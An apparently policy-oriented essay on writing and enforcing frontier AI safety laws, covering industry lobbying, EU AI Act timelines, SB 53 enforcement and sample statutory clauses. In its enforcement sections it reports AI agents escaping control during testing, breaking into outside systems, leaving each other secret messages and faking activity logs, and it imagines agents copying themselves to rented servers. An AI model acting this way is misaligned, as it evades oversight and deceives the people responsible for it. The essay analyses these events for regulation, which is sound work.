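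Lobbyists seem to do better when the public isn't paying attention. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

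Companies therefore had an advantage while there were no AI laws to repeal. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 changed that, and anyone who wants to remove them must now pass legislation. The 99 to 1 vote shows how hard that can be. But companies would regain the advantage if Congress enacted a weak law with broad preemption, because safety advocates would then need a new federal law to strengthen the rules.

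The findings on agency rules are more worrying for the testing clause, which lets a regulator choose additional tests and safeguards. That is sensible when technology changes quickly, but it also moves some of the most important decisions into agency rulemaking, where companies usually do well and which few journalists cover.

### What limits the influence

**Open records.** Until October 16, only a small number of congressional offices had seen Anthropic's draft. Within days of its publication, several experts had found its worst features and the company had promised changes. This is only one case, and the changes were only promised, but it suggests that legislatures should publish the text that companies send them. Lobbyists could still explain the same ideas by phone, but people could compare a company's wording with a bill, which gives much better evidence of influence than a general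 statement of support or opposition.

Legislators with independent technical experts on staff don't have to choose between trusting a company and ignoring it. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year, but stopped funding it in 1995. Leading the Future raised about six times that amount in 2025. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government and civil society with money that doesn't come from the industry. The source of the money matters because companies have helped to fund technical staff in government. The former staffer they interviewed thought that more technical staff sometimes made congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That might be because the staff understand the subject or because of who pays them, and an outsider would struggle to tell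 which.

The Department of Commerce already has a testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Great American AI Act would establish the center in law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would make the center harder to abolish, but a director whom a politician can dismiss may find it difficult to publish an unwelcome result.

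**Rival lobbies.** AI companies disagree enough to expose some of each other's weak arguments. Anthropic supported SB 53 when the main business groups did not, and Kaplan's reply to OpenAI's proposal on perplexity gave legislators information that OpenAI had less reason to emphasize. But this helps only where the companies disagree. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft would both preempt the state frontier laws. No large developer has much reason to argue for a regulator that can quickly block its models, so organizations with less money have to make that argument.

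**Public alarm.** In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that business loses much of its influence when voters pay attention to an issue. Recent AI policy fits that finding. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, and Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft looked worse in October than it would have in June, before a summer of similar incidents. But public attention doesn't last, and companies can also use it to their advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race but notes that Anthropic is winning that race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In Yandle's terms, a frightened public acts as the Baptists, who support a rule on moral grounds, but a drafter still has to check the text for provisions that benefit the bootleggers,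 who profit from it.

Technical staff are probably the most useful of these limits for the detailed decisions a regulator makes in years when nobody is alarmed. Open records are cheaper and quicker to introduce, and they help every organization that can't afford its own lobbyists.

### The testing clause with open records

The drafter can't write rules for the legislature's own meetings into the testing clause, but can cover the regulator that will apply it:

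> When the regulator receives draft wording or written advice about a rule or order under this law from a covered developer, or from anyone a covered developer pays for such work, it must publish the material within 14 days. It may remove only trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Each month it must publish a list of its meetings and calls with these developers and the people they pay for such work, including the subject of each. Part of every developer's fee must pay for technical staff that the regulator alone hires and directs. These staff may not work for a covered developer for one year after leaving the regulator.

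Developers would pay for the staff, as they pay for the auditor, but could not choose them or threaten to withdraw their funding. The one-year ban would deter some good candidates, who could earn far more at a frontier company, so the regulator would have to pay well above normal government salaries. If the clause became federal law, the drafter should add a sentence that lets states impose stricter duties. Companies would fight that sentence harder than the rest of the clause, and a sponsor who had to compromise could offer them a single national form for incident reports.

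## Enforcing the mandate and keeping it current

A developer that loses the argument over the testing clause in the legislature can still get what it wanted if nobody enforces the clause, or if models change so much that the clause no longer fits them. Of the four laws, only the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have much of a record on either point.

### How far the law runs behind the models

| Step in the EU's AI Act | Date | Time since proposal | A leading model at the time |
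|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – | GPT-3 |
| EU governments give final approval | May 2024 | 3 years, 1 month | GPT-4o |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 4 years, 3 months | o3 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years, 3 months | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Models from before August 2025 must comply | August 2027 | 6 years, 3 months | unknown |

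GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The Act's threshold for systemic risk is about 30 times higher, so the strictest duties in the final text would not have applied to GPT-3, the best-known model when the Act was proposed.

Models kept improving after the text was final. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scores 30 points above o3.

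Some of the delay was useful, because the 2021 proposal hardly mentioned general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it within a year, the Act would probably have contained no duties for frontier developers. The last year of delay was deliberate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally. Since then, it has been able to compel them.

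California moved much faster, taking less than six months to put its transparency duties into effect. Senator Wiener added them to SB 53 on July 9, 2025, when o3 was a leading model. Governor Newsom signed the bill 82 days later, after the release of GPT-5, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, shortly after GPT-5.2 came out.

Correcting SB 53 is taking longer than passing it did. In July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap in the law's definition of an incident, and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to close it that December. An ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect on January 1, 2028, nearly 18 months after the attack. The legislature can make a bill effective immediately only by a two-thirds vote.

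### Six ways to update a mandate

| Method | Who decides | Speed so far | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review (SB 53) | a state department recommends, the legislature decides | first recommendations due by January 1, 2027 | the legislature ignores them |
| Power to change thresholds (EU) | the Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | no change to the 10²⁵ figure since 2024 | the number changes when the measure itself is wrong |
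| Code of practice (EU) | independent experts draft, the Commission approves | about nine months, ten weeks late | companies refuse to sign |
| Technical standards (EU) | European standards bodies | requested in 2023, missed an April 2025 deadline | duties wait for the standards |
| Agency rules (US) | an agency, subject to the courts | often several years | a court rejects the rule |
| Expiry date | the legislature | known in advance | a useful law lapses |

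People disagree about whether SB 53's yearly review is enough. Newsom's office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it "lacks updateability" and argues that agencies should be able to set standards and hold companies to them. The objection is more convincing, because the review produces only advice. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has some power to make rules, but the text of the law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets it use that power to recognize federal reporting rules at least equivalent to the state's. That wouldn't help the office fix a definition that misses the events it wants to hear about.

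The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* takes the opposite view, praising SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment and for basing rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. That is a reasonable way to write a first law, but such a law needs a quick way to add a rule once someone demonstrates a risk.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which could cover a small model distilled from a large one. The American state laws have no equivalent. But the Commission can't use these powers to rewrite the Act's definition of a serious incident.

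Codes and standards let experts supply details that legislators would get wrong, but both have missed their deadlines in Europe. The Code of Practice was due on May 2, 2025 and appeared on July 10, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards were still unfinished that November, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. A statute that depends on a standard should therefore contain a simpler duty that applies until the standard is ready.

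American agencies are often slow too. In 2009 Congress's audit office examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules within a year of Nvidia's redesign, but export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a draft and consider comments.

Since 2024, federal agencies have also had less freedom to interpret old statutes to cover new technology. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the 40-year-old doctrine under which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If a federal law covered "frontier models" without defining them, and the Commerce Department decided that the term included distilled models, a court could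 reject that interpretation.

The ruling still allows Congress to give an agency the power to define a term. A court then mainly asks whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons. State courts have their own rules on deference, but a drafter in any state should write the power explicitly into the law. A court struck down the Department of Agriculture's *Salmonella* limits because they went beyond the department's authority.

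Whoever can update a law also needs evidence for doing so. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict how states share what they learn about companies' internal use of models, so the legislators who would have to update those laws may never see that information.

An expiry date forces the legislature to look at a law again, but it also lets a company that opposes the law get rid of it by delaying renewal instead of having to win a repeal. Baumgartner's study of lobbying found that preventing a vote is much easier than winning one. Even a law with broad support can lapse. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed for about six weeks after Congress failed to renew it by September 30, 2025. Expiry dates suit individual orders and technical methods better than the basic duties to test and report.

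### The enforcement record

California has announced no penalty under SB 53, and the European Commission has announced none against a developer of general-purpose models. California also has not published how many incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If OpenAI did break its own framework, it could be fined under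 SB 53.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

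Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first on a benchmark of autonomous work, and OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

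An ambiguous promise restrains a developer very little if the developer can explain what it means on the day it releases the model. This is true even if OpenAI's reading is what its staff had always meant. The law should include a rule for interpreting unclear frameworks, because companies will write many of them.

California responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly with older laws. Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and learned of the attack only when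 Hugging Face told it. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In August OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also wants any profits from the violations and a court order to stop them, and the order may matter more to OpenAI than the money. OpenAI told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations by two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people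 a company misled, which could make the total much larger.

Alabama has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, about five weeks before California served its own (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). General investigative powers can evidently be enough to start an inquiry after an event becomes public, but they are less useful for finding events that nobody has disclosed.

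According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), Europe's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn. The office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which it asks a developer about its practices. These continued after August 2, but the office has since also sent formal requests for information, including to OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026, before its new powers began, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under an older law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images made with the chatbot Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

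The lack of penalties is little guide to whether developers comply. Suppose they committed five punishable breaches in SB 53's first year, and the state had a 10% chance of discovering each one and finishing the case within the year. There would still be a 59% chance of no penalties that year. The EU's powers are only a few months old, and a careful investigation can take longer than that. A drafter can infer only that companies have not yet seen what a breach of either law costs, whereas Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they already knew what a breach would cost them.

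### Signs that a mandate is failing

A legislature can judge whether a safety law is working better by comparing companies' frameworks than by counting fines. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, a congressional committee compared the plans that five oil companies had filed for a large spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plans were nearly identical, and several described how to protect walruses, which do not live there. The same contractor had helped prepare them, and the government had approved them all. Some similarity is harmless, since two AI developers may sensibly use the same bioweapons test. It becomes suspicious when companies with different models and security problems give the same reasons in the same words, or when a framework describes a safeguard that the company's product doesn't have.

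Another sign is that the public learns of serious events from someone other than the regulator. This happened with the Hugging Face attack. California said that SB 53 did not require a report on it, and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. Mission Local's account of the attack describes agents that left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which is evidence of the deception that SB 53 requires for a report. The investigators had access only because OpenAI granted it, for an 18-day period that it chose, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of its more than 80 losses of control.

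Good scores alongside serious accidents suggest that a law is measuring the wrong thing. BP's refinery in Texas City had a recorded injury rate well below the industry average in 2004, but accidents there killed three workers that year. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 more. The injury rate mostly reflected common accidents such as falls, and managers who relied on it missed the deterioration of the equipment. AI regulators may face a similar problem. Anthropic's most capable model had the best score in its automated audits in 2026, the same year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that agents had broken into outside systems. That doesn't prove the audits are misleading, partly because companies now run many more agents. A regulator needs to know both the number of incidents and the hours that agents work, because if incidents rise from 10 to 30 while hours rise from 1 million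 to 6 million, the rate has halved.

Some legal duties fail because regulators check compliance poorly. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. Researchers looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18, though they could not tell how many of the other employers used such a tool. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

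SB 53 may have the same problem. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An official who has received no summary can't easily tell whether it is late, the developer chose a longer schedule, or the developer made no assessment. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a legislative hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

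### The testing clause with a review date

The testing clause already lets the regulator order a new test or safeguard, but its thresholds, its three named dangers and its list of reportable events are fixed. The drafter can add this:

> Each year, the regulator must publish a review that states which duties it checked at each developer, what it found, how many reports it received, and which serious events it learned of in some other way. The review must also assess whether the thresholds, named dangers and reportable events still serve the purpose of this law, and whether spending and computing power are still the right measures. The regulator may, by rule, change a threshold or measure, name a further danger, or add a reportable event. Before it raises a threshold, it must name the developers that the change would release from the law. In an emergency it may make a rule immediately, but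 that rule expires after six months. The regulator may suspend a duty for up to a year if the duty no longer serves its purpose, but only the legislature may repeal one. If a developer's framework is ambiguous, the reading that requires more safeguards applies until the developer publishes an amendment. The legislature must hold a public hearing on this law within three years, but the law remains in force if the legislature does not act.

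Under the first sentence, a regulator that checked nothing would have to publish that fact, and a legislator could ask about it before the next disaster. The regulator could also act within weeks on what it learned. If agents began copying themselves to rented servers, for example, it could make that a reportable event under an emergency rule while it consulted on a permanent one.

Under the sentence on ambiguity, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards, but only after openly amending its framework. Cautious lawyers may respond to such a rule by promising less, though the regulator can limit this by ordering a specific safeguard when a framework is too thin.

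Companies will object most to the power to add duties, and with some reason, because a hostile official could use it to burden one developer. The clause limits this power to thresholds, measures, dangers and events, and a court could still strike down a rule that didn't serve the law's stated purpose. If the sponsor has to concede something, making emergency rules expire sooner would be a smaller loss than setting an expiry date for the whole law.
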